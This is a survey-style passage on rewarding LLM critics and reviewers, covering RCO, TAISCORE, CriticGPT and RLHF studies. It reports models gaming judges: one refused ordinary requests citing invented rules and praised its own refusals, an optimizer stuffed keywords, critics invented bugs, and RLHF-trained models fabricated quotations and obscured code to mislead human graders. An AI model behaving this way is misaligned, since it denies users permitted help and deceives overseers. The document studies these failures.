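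Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, penalise "hallucinatory critiques". One model solves the problem, criticises its own solution and corrects it. Each critique's reward is the share of subsequent corrections that are right, minus 1 if the critique is a hallucination. The penalty is another verdict reward, because a critique counts as a hallucination only if it finds fault with a right answer or finds no fault in a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the critique alleges an error, the training does not check whether that error is real.

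Bao and colleagues compared three versions of the hallucination penalty: −1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, 0 and 1, and −1 and 1. The first two differ only by a constant, so on average they should train the model identically. Their scores nevertheless differed by 0.7 to 1.4 points, which gives an idea of the noise in these experiments. The third version doubles the difference between the two values and scored highest by 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is no larger than the noise. Removing the entire reward for critiques lowered scores by about 5 points, but this doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward for successful corrections.

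The penalty also did not stop criticism from turning right answers into wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened on 6.4% of problems, compared with 5.1% to 5.8% for the four rival methods. However, criticism also fixed more wrong answers, 11.7% compared with at most 8.3% for the other methods.

Combining verdict and effect rewards has helped outside mathematics too. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained critics for generated websites. A critic rewarded only for verdicts did better on one benchmark, and one rewarded only for helping the revision did better on another. A critic trained in stages with both rewards beat both, scoring 41.5 and 38.9 on the two benchmarks, against 38.0 and 34.6 for the critic rewarded only for helping the revision.

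### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can still receive any of these verdict rewards for a lucky guess backed by wrong reasons. The risk is greater than when rewarding answers to mathematics problems, which have so many possible values that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured this difference. When models solved mathematics problems, they very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers also had models compare two responses to a prompt, write a critique and choose the better one. Among the correct choices, the critique was flawed 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of judging. In one example, the critic called two accounts of the French Revolution factually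 correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

These figures may overstate the problem. A critique counted as flawed if another model found that it didn't match a human reviewer's points, so a valid point the human hadn't mentioned could count against it. The comparisons also covered general responses, not just mathematics.

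*AdvancedMathBench* tested eleven models on judging mathematical proofs that experts had already annotated. On average, the models rejected 57.5% of the invalid proofs, but they rejected only 45.2% for adequate reasons. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.5, which wrote the best proofs of the models tested. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed when the benchmark also checked the reasons, presumably because those proofs had no fatal error to find.

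### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues propose comparing each critique with one written by a person. They first asked a model whether a critique was correct. On 49 critiques with known labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique.

Their training reward is therefore 0 for the wrong choice and 1 for the right choice, with a bonus if the critique overlaps enough with the human one. The overlap score measures both how many of the human's points the critic found and how many of the critic's points the human shared. Rewarding only the first tended to cause reward hacking, probably because a critic could collect the bonus by listing every complaint it could think of.

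Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus on comparisons that had no human critique. They had to keep updating this model during training because it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

The bonus modestly improved the critic's choices. The seven benchmark scores listed in the paper average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, though the paper prints the first average as 64.8%. The critiques changed more. A critic rewarded only for its choices relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while one rewarded for its reasons more often used words like "incorrect" and "unusable".

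Better reasons also led to better revisions, although the reward did not depend on the revisions. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers using only the critiques. It scored 87.2% on a programming test and 68.4% on a mathematics test with critiques from the critic rewarded for its reasons, compared with 82.3% and 67.0% with critiques from the critic rewarded only for its choices.

The same approach seems to work for proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* compares a critic trained on verdicts alone with one trained on verdicts and reasons. The critic rewarded for reasons rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, while the other rejected 67.3%, and both accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few proofs at most.

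Shao and colleagues apply a similar reward to a model that criticises its own proofs. Without it, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate critic could easily find flaws. They gave the proof 76% of the reward and the self-critique 24%, and the self-critique had to predict the right score and describe real flaws. A model with a bad proof could therefore still earn some reward by describing its flaws accurately. They also found that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, so rewarding the reasons takes less work than it first appears.

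## Writing critics rewarded by a model's score of the revision

Love poems and policy briefs have no answer key, so developers who train critics of such writing by how their critiques affect the revision usually have another model score it. That weakens the penalty for false critiques, because a critic whose bad advice makes the text worse loses reward only if the scoring model gives the revision a lower score.

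Truth is also harder to define here. A critique like "the report cites no sources" is plainly true or false, but one like "the ending comes too soon" is partly a matter of taste.

### Counting the revisions that a judge prefers

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* introduced a method called RCO, short for refinement-oriented critique optimization. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the actor writes five revisions in response to each critique. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the draft twice, in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first or second. The utility of a critique is the average result:

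U(c) = (1/M) × Σ s(y_j, y0),

where M is the number of revisions and s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. A critique whose revisions win seven of the ten comparisons, tie one and lose two has a utility of 0.75.

Training moves the critic towards a target distribution in which each critique's original probability is multiplied by exp(U(c)/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β gives utility more weight. If β were 0.1, the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.9 would rise by a factor of e², or about 7, relative to that of a critique with a utility of 0.7. The judge sees the drafts and revisions but not the critiques.

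For comparison, the researchers had the same judge pick the better critique from each pair, and they trained other critics on those choices. They measured every critic's utility as a percentage, with GPT-4 as the judge. Critiques from an untrained LLaMA-2-7B scored 70.8. Training on judged critique quality raised that to 72.3, and RCO raised it to 81.1. Across all five models the researchers trained, the averages were 70.7, 73.3 and 81.0. Actors that revised without any critique scored 72.6, so on average the untrained critics were less useful than no critique, and the quality-trained ones helped only slightly.

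RCO had an advantage in this test because it trained critics on the same quantity that the test measured. Switching the judge from Qwen to GPT-4 guards against Qwen's quirks, but not against preferences that both judges share. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, actors revising with the LLaMA-2-7B critic got 48.9% right before training, 55.3% after quality training and 64.3% after RCO. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 19.7%, 20.5% and 24.2%. So a reward based on a judge's preferences did produce real improvements, at least on tasks where answers could be checked, but the dialogue and summarization results have no such check.

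People also compared critiques of 200 responses, with LLaMA-3-8B as the critic. They preferred the RCO critique to the quality-trained one in 38% of cases and the reverse in 29.5%, with the rest ties. They preferred the RCO revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. For dialogue, which had only 40 responses, they preferred the quality-trained critiques, 42.5% to 25%. The researchers note that the critiques people liked best did not always lead to the revisions they liked best.

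Raters could name accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness as their main reason for preferring a critique. The researchers conclude that RCO critiques were correct and easy to act on, while quality-trained critiques were more thorough but vaguer and occasionally wrong. This is some human evidence that effect training didn't make the critiques less true, but it is fairly weak because the raters chose between whole critiques and didn't count false claims.

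RCO also made critics better judges. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two responses, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 59.5 to 67.1 with RCO and fell to 55.8 with quality training. In *Critique-RL*, by contrast, the revision reward made some critics' verdicts worse.

### One critic trained with three rewards

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rewards for writing critics. The critic and the actor both started as Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B was the judge. They trained the critic separately with each of three rewards:

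- The gain reward is 1 if the judge finds the revision better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if the revision is worse. The judge doesn't see the critique. This is close to RCO's utility with a single revision.
- The quality reward depends only on the critique and the draft. The judge scores the critique from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as whether it is specific and whether it describes the draft accurately, and the reward is the average.
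- TAISCORE, the targeted actionable improvement score, depends on the draft, critique and revision together. The judge considers whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the critique and the revision stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

Of the three rewards, only the gain reward depends entirely on a critique's effect on the score. The other two also reward truth, to the extent that the judge can recognise it.

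Kim and colleagues' main test of the critics was indirect. They had the actor revise its drafts using each critic's feedback, and kept 6,000 revisions that a judge preferred to the drafts. They then trained the actor on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable and the other less so. The table shows how well the actor then wrote without a critic's help. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, and the HelloBench column shows results for that benchmark's long-form text generation tasks.

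| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench text generation |
|---|---|---|
| None (actor before DPO) | 72.33 ± 0.08 | 39.14 ± 1.76 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 ± 0.14 | 50.93 ± 2.18 |
| 8B critic, gain reward | 75.63 ± 0.09 | 45.14 ± 2.48 |
| 8B critic, quality reward | 75.18 ± 0.11 | 49.75 ± 4.32 |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE | 75.96 ± 0.12 | 53.78 ± 1.58 |

On WritingBench, the three rewards scored less than a point apart. This may be partly because the filter discards most of the revisions that a bad critique made worse. The differences were much larger on HelloBench, where the gain reward scored 8.6 points below TAISCORE and 5.8 below the untrained 120B critic. The quality reward scored 4 points below TAISCORE, but that gap is smaller than the spread in its own scores, so HelloBench doesn't clearly separate the two.

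The spreads are standard deviations over three sets of outputs from the same trained actor. They don't include the variation from retraining the critic, which could be larger. On HelloBench's other set of tasks, open-ended questions, scores for the three rewards ranged from 35.4 to 36.5 with spreads of about 2.5, so there was no clear difference.

Models scored all of these tests. Kim and colleagues also asked three students to compare responses to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, the students preferred the TAISCORE-trained actor to the original actor 42 times and the original 3 times. Against the actor trained with the 120B critic's feedback, the TAISCORE-trained actor won 35 to 7. But the students didn't compare the three rewards with one another, so the evidence that TAISCORE beats the gain reward comes entirely from model judges.

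The students saw only the responses, not the critiques. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the RCO researchers had people check a critic's individual claims before and after training, so nobody knows whether either reward made false claims more common.

### What a second draft gains without a critique

As with code, a revision can beat the draft just because the actor tried again. To measure this, Kim and colleagues had the original actor revise the same WritingBench drafts with different feedback, and included every revision. The drafts averaged 72.33.

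| Feedback | Points gained |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic request for improvement | 1.01 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| 8B critic, quality reward | 1.90 |
| 8B critic, gain reward | 2.11 |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the TAISCORE critic would have happened without it. Its critiques added 1.81 points beyond a plain second draft, and the gain-trained critic's added 1.14. The generic request added almost nothing, so the benefit must come from a critique's comments on the particular text.

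A critique of a different text lowered the gain by 0.42 points compared with no critique. The actor evidently responds to the critique's content, and irrelevant advice does some harm. The revisions still scored higher than the drafts, so a developer who looked only at the gain would conclude that critiques of the wrong text helped.

The size of this second-draft effect varies a lot between tasks. In the website tests of *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, a model trained to revise without critiques scored 40.0 on one benchmark and 26.7 on the other. Scores with the trained critic were 1.5 points higher on the first benchmark, at 41.5, and 12.2 points higher on the second, at 38.9.

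For training, what matters is how much of this undeserved gain reaches the critic as reward. The gain after critique i can be split into four parts:

gain_i = b + v_i + h_i + e_i.

Here b is the average gain from a second draft written without a critique, v_i is the real improvement due to the critique, h_i is any extra score from edits that don't improve the text, and e_i is random variation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. Its examples of bias include favouring long answers and answers that assert their own quality.

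As in CTRL's training, b cancels out when GRPO compares several critiques of one draft, but the other three parts remain.

Kim and colleagues used only one revision per critique, so chance affects each critique's reward. Suppose that four critiques are equally good and that each revision has an 80% chance of beating the draft. In 41% of such groups, exactly one revision loses. Its critique then gets an advantage of −1.73, while the other three get +0.58. These errors cancel out over many groups because they aren't biased towards any kind of critique, but they slow learning. RCO reduces the problem by averaging over five revisions.

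The judge's biases don't cancel out. If advice to add headings reliably leads to revisions that the judge overrates, that advice gets a positive advantage in group after group. The critic would learn to ask for headings whether or not the text needed them, and probably to invent a reason too.

TAISCORE is meant to reward only v_i. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. This should reduce the credit a critique gets for luck or for headings it didn't ask for. It won't help if the critic asks for headings and the judge agrees that their absence was a real weakness. Because the judge now reads the critique, the critic can also earn reward by persuading the judge.

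### How much of TAISCORE's advantage comes from better credit

TAISCORE also has a finer scale than the gain reward, which has only three possible values. When all four revisions in a group beat their draft, they get the same gain reward, but their scores from 1 to 10 can still differ.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, show that the judge's rating scale alone can matter. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that either marked each criterion on a list true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. The models trained on ratings still did better in seven of eight comparisons, though often by less than the spread between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties, which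 gave more groups of answers a training signal.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a majority vote of three stronger models rather than with people. Still, the result makes Kim and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. They didn't test a gain reward with ten levels, so some of TAISCORE's advantage may come from its finer scale rather than from crediting the right critiques.

An effect reward can work well when the outcome is clear. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to advise an agent partway through a task, rewarding the critic only for whether the agent eventually succeeded. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with the untrained critic and 46.9% with the trained one. The trained critic also raised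 the success rate of Kimi K3, a much larger model not used in the training, from 38.6% to 51.0%.

Polezhaev and colleagues also let the agent finish the task only once per critique, so their reward was noisy too. That makes chance a less likely reason for the gain reward's weak results in writing, although they compared 16 critiques at a time instead of four. Coarse scores and biased judging seem more likely causes. However, their critic may do a different job from a writing critic. They warn that on tasks solvable in a single step, a critic's best strategy may be to solve the task itself and tell the agent to copy the solution.

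### Better critiques that the actor can't carry out

If effect rewards have these problems, a developer might prefer to reward critiques for their quality. Kim and colleagues tested what that would achieve by replacing small untrained critics with larger ones while keeping the draft and the actor the same. The judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher in all five comparisons. But the actor didn't follow them much more closely, and in two comparisons it followed them less closely.

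In one example, a martial-arts story, the 8B critic recommended a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the actor added both. The 32B critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's storyline, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the 32B critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the actor carried out only isolated pieces of it. The actor scored 3.50 for following that critique, compared with 8.75 for following the simpler one.

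In another case, both critics asked for recent references in a report on quantum computing, but the actor couldn't look any up. Given the larger critic's advice, it added named references, making citation claims that Kim and colleagues describe as weakly grounded. The critics were right that the report needed references, but acting on their criticism probably made it less reliable. A judge that doesn't check citations could easily score such a revision higher.

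Kim and colleagues conclude that larger critics bring little average improvement in the revisions, but their results are a bit more favourable than that. With the Qwen3-8B actor, moving from an 8B to a 32B critic increased the gain by 0.094 on a ten-point scale, or 0.94 on the 100-point scale of the tables above. That is about half of what the TAISCORE critic added beyond a plain second draft. The gain rose at least slightly in all five comparisons. Using a larger actor with the same critiques helped more, adding 3.1 to 5.6 points on the 100-point scale.

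Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found a similar pattern across five tasks. They varied the size of an untrained critic from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In meeting planning, this changed the share of valid schedules by at most 9 points, while varying the size of the revising model over the same range changed it by 32. Even so, the smallest critic did about 10 points better than no critique. In one schedule with two errors, the smallest critic found one and the largest found both. The researchers also scored samples of critiques by hand, including for whether they were misleading, but none came from a critic trained on the effect of its critiques.

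The best critique may therefore depend on the model that uses it, and this is an argument for rewarding effect. Kim and colleagues trained three TAISCORE critics with different actors and then used each to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B brought it to 75.96 on WritingBench. The critic trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model brought it to 75.08, and the one trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model brought it to 74.62. Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic, which brought it to 75.41. Much of what the training taught, then, was specific to one actor. The experiment doesn't show whether the critics learned to give advice at the right level of difficulty or learned which phrases prompt that actor to make edits the judge likes.

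### Keeping critiques that pass two checks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, deal with undeserved credit by filtering. A weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. In symbols,

keep = [revision is correct] × [critique is relevant and useful],

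where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. Their reason for the second check is that a correct revision alone can let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. The critic itself isn't trained. The stronger model learns from the surviving critiques to answer as if it had already read one.

This is a stricter version of the idea behind TAISCORE. A high overall impression can't make up for failing either check. A relevant critique that contains a false claim could still pass both. The first check also needs a known answer or a testable instruction, and most writing tasks have neither.

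To test whether the quality of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues reused critiques across 16 answers to the same question. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the opposite. The figures are the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16.

| Feedback | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
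|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| Worst critique | 83.33% | 87.99% |
| Random critique | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Best critique | 92.42% | 90.94% |

On the science questions, critiques chosen because they fixed one answer also did well across the whole set of answers. This suggests that their success was more than luck, although the set includes the answer they had already fixed. On IFEval, even the worst critique scored 10 points higher than no critique, and the best added only 3 more. The baseline had no second draft, so most of the improvement may have come from revising the answer, whatever the critique said.

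The revision results of Zhang and colleagues have the same problem. Scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points in eight settings after a round of feedback from a judge, but Zhang and colleagues compared the revisions with first drafts, not with revisions made without feedback. The judge also had access to the grading criteria when it chose what the actor should improve.

Training on the filtered critiques raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but had fallen to 39.3% by the last round. Jin and colleagues didn't compare their filter with one that checked only the outcome, so it is unclear how much the relevance check contributed.

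### Judges that training learns to exploit

All of the writing results depend on the judge staying reliable while a model trains against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that judges often became unreliable. They trained ordinary answer-writing models, not critics, with rewards from small judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then checked the results with gpt-oss-120b itself.

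With judges that gave a score immediately, the answer-writing models eventually earned close to the maximum reward while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Neither did giving the judges lists of criteria for each task or adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, because scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one model had learned to get high scores from both judges by declining ordinary requests, citing invented rules against them and praising its own refusals. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b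 several times to warn it about the pattern, without success.

The judge in Kim and colleagues' study was also gpt-oss-120b. They compared its TAISCORE ratings with those of Claude Opus 4.8 on 800 revisions. The two models agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither rated as a tie, and their top choices overlapped for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement supports the judge's ratings of ordinary critiques, but the critiques came from Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' results also show that one trick can fool judges from different model families, so two judges can agree and both be wrong.

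The TAISCORE critic shows no sign of having found anything similar, and the students' strong preference for its actor is evidence that it didn't. It also had much less opportunity to do so. Kim and colleagues trained on 6,000 prompts with four critiques each, or about 24,000 critiques if they used each prompt once. The models in Liu and colleagues' study had written at least 700,000 answers before their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to climb steeply.

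A critic trained on gain alone can fool the judge only through the actor's revisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that did something similar. It could change only the instructions given to another model, whose explanations the judge scored. The optimizer exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by rewriting the instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed paragraph full of them, which raised the score without adding any content.

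## Critics and answers rewarded by human approval

People who rate answers under time pressure miss errors too, though a person would probably have noticed the invented rules that Liu and colleagues' model used to get high scores from model judges. Human ratings are also expensive, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect a limited number and train a reward model to predict the rest. A second model then learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. This can reward falsehood if the raters are fooled or the reward model predicts their ratings badly.

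One response is to help the raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguished between producing an answer, judging whether it has a flaw, and writing a critique that names the flaw. They trained OpenAI models to do all three by imitating human examples, mostly on summaries, with no reward for persuading anyone. People who could see the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. A model that judges better than it criticises may be detecting flaws it doesn't report, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closes in larger models. Their critique task also required the model to name a flaw even when the answer was perfect, so a developer would need the separate judgement to decide when to ask for a critique.

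### Planting bugs for the critic to find

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained as a critic on human approval. CriticGPT reads a question and a program written to answer it, then comments on the lines it finds fault with. The model has long been superseded, but the way its developers collected ratings is still instructive.

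They expected ratings of ordinary critiques to be unreliable. A contractor might be unable to check an obscure claim, might overlook a serious bug that the critique had also missed, or might prefer one writing style. So they had each contractor insert a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor was also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

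The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rating, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT using those predictions as the reward.

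The person giving approval therefore knew of at least one real bug, having planted it, and a critic couldn't easily fool them about it. The critic's other claims got less scrutiny, because the contractor had to check each one by hand. Planting bugs seems to have mattered a great deal, since critics trained only on ratings of unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug as a reference.

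### More bugs found, more bugs invented

On programs with planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. In the 10% of cases where a separately trained bug detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

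CriticGPT had a smaller advantage on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. Raters preferred its critiques of these bugs to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, according to a chart in the paper that doesn't print the exact figures. In one published sample, a function is supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir. It checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also accept a folder called /safedir2. CriticGPT found this flaw. It then listed as another problem that the program opened files only for reading, and wrote that all the problems it had listed "must be addressed".

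The published version of CriticGPT includes a search step that controls how many complaints it makes. The search generates 28 samples per program, forcing the critic to comment on more passages than it otherwise would, and keeps the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + k × number of passages criticised.

As an invented example, suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. With k at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With k at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins despite its lower score. At higher values of k, the critiques find more real bugs but also include more spurious complaints. McAleese and colleagues chose a setting that averages four comments, and they say they don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

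Reinforcement learning without the search made the critic more cautious. It made fewer spurious complaints than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the naturally occurring bugs. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources, it made fewer spurious complaints and missed fewer of those bugs. So training on human approval didn't produce a critic that invented more bugs, as far as the raters could tell. But the raters came from the same pool whose approval had trained the critic, so a false claim that fooled them would have raised the reward without being counted as spurious.

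### Whether the critiques helped people judge

Contractors also wrote reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote unaided. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the unaided ones.

Raters preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same as CriticGPT's 62.8% on its own, so deleting false claims didn't visibly increase approval. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures come from separate comparisons with overlapping margins of error, but it is a concern for anyone using approval as a reward. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, reports that assisted people outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, but the experiment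 measured which review another trainer preferred.

Another experiment used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT alleged a problem in an answer, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Many of the problems that second raters accepted were probably real. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had alleged a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. A convincing false critique could also lower a rating, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented bugs.

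In the experiment with a known right answer, contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running any code, and the critiques did not help significantly. The bugs were probably too hard for the critic to find, since it was an early version without the search step and the team had sampled many times to get solutions to such hard problems. Still, this is the paper's only test of whether the critiques led people to more correct verdicts.

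### Reviewers that programmers can switch off

OpenAI has since deployed a different code reviewer, trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. In the team's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could do both. The team chose to miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms further, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

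They want each comment to be worth its cost. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, S the cost it saves when correct, V the cost of checking it and F the damage done by a false alarm, its expected value is

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F.

A comment is worth making when this is positive, which means p > (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is then worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 21% sure of it. The reviewer must be about 94% sure of a flaw that would waste 6 minutes, so most nitpicks aren't worth reporting even when they're true.

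The figures from deployment mostly measure how comments affect programmers. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of comments, and over 80% of reactions are positive. A programmer who knows the code is a better judge than a hurried stranger, but may still act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. Codex often helps make the change, so the criticism may be approved by a model from the same family as the one that wrote it. Trębacz and colleagues also say that merged code now needs fewer bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures.

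Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the code-writing model is learning to evade the reviewer, since both are the same underlying model. Programmers act on 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human code, rates the researchers consider similar. For checks used during training, they reverse their priorities, putting catching errors first and accepting some false alarms.

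False alarms remain a practical problem for others. storaged (2026), a project that develops Linux storage software, ran a model over its code repeatedly and fixed what it found each time. By the last run the model was finding almost no real bugs, and false alarms and nitpicks seemed to outnumber new discoveries. This can happen even if the reviewer gets no worse. If it finds half of the remaining bugs in each run and always adds one false alarm, a program with eight bugs gets four real reports in the first run, two in the second and one in the third, with one false alarm each time. CriticGPT trained mainly on programs that contained a planted bug, so bug-free code would have been an unfamiliar and harder test. Reducing false alarms is also the main aim of OpenAI's newer security reviewer, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*.

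### Answers that mislead hurried readers

The best-known evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead people comes from answers, not critiques. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks. In the first, based on the QuALITY reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. This argument served the same purpose as a critique written for a judge. In the second, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 unit tests per problem.

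No one scored the answers during training. For QuALITY, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they observed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

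People then judged the models' output without knowing whether it came from before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The passages average about 5,000 tokens and take well over ten minutes to read. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

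| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time, though they had already been wrong more than 40% of the time before training.

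The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. Readers used the full three minutes with both the original and trained models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The original models had already fabricated evidence, but the trained ones did it more convincingly. One argued that free access to journals would enrich publishers, and supported this with invented quotations full of economic statistics. A reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

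Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these models gave more correct outputs and misled people much less. On QuALITY their arguments were often unconvincing, which is consistent with a reward that didn't depend on the arguments. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behaviour, but it leaves open whether rewards in ordinary RLHF have such flaws.

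### What the models and graders couldn't see

Researchers outside the original team later inspected the published code and concluded that the QuALITY setup was much less ordinary than the paper implied. During training, the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o could answer well over 90% of the questions from the full passages, so its judgments are reasonably credible.

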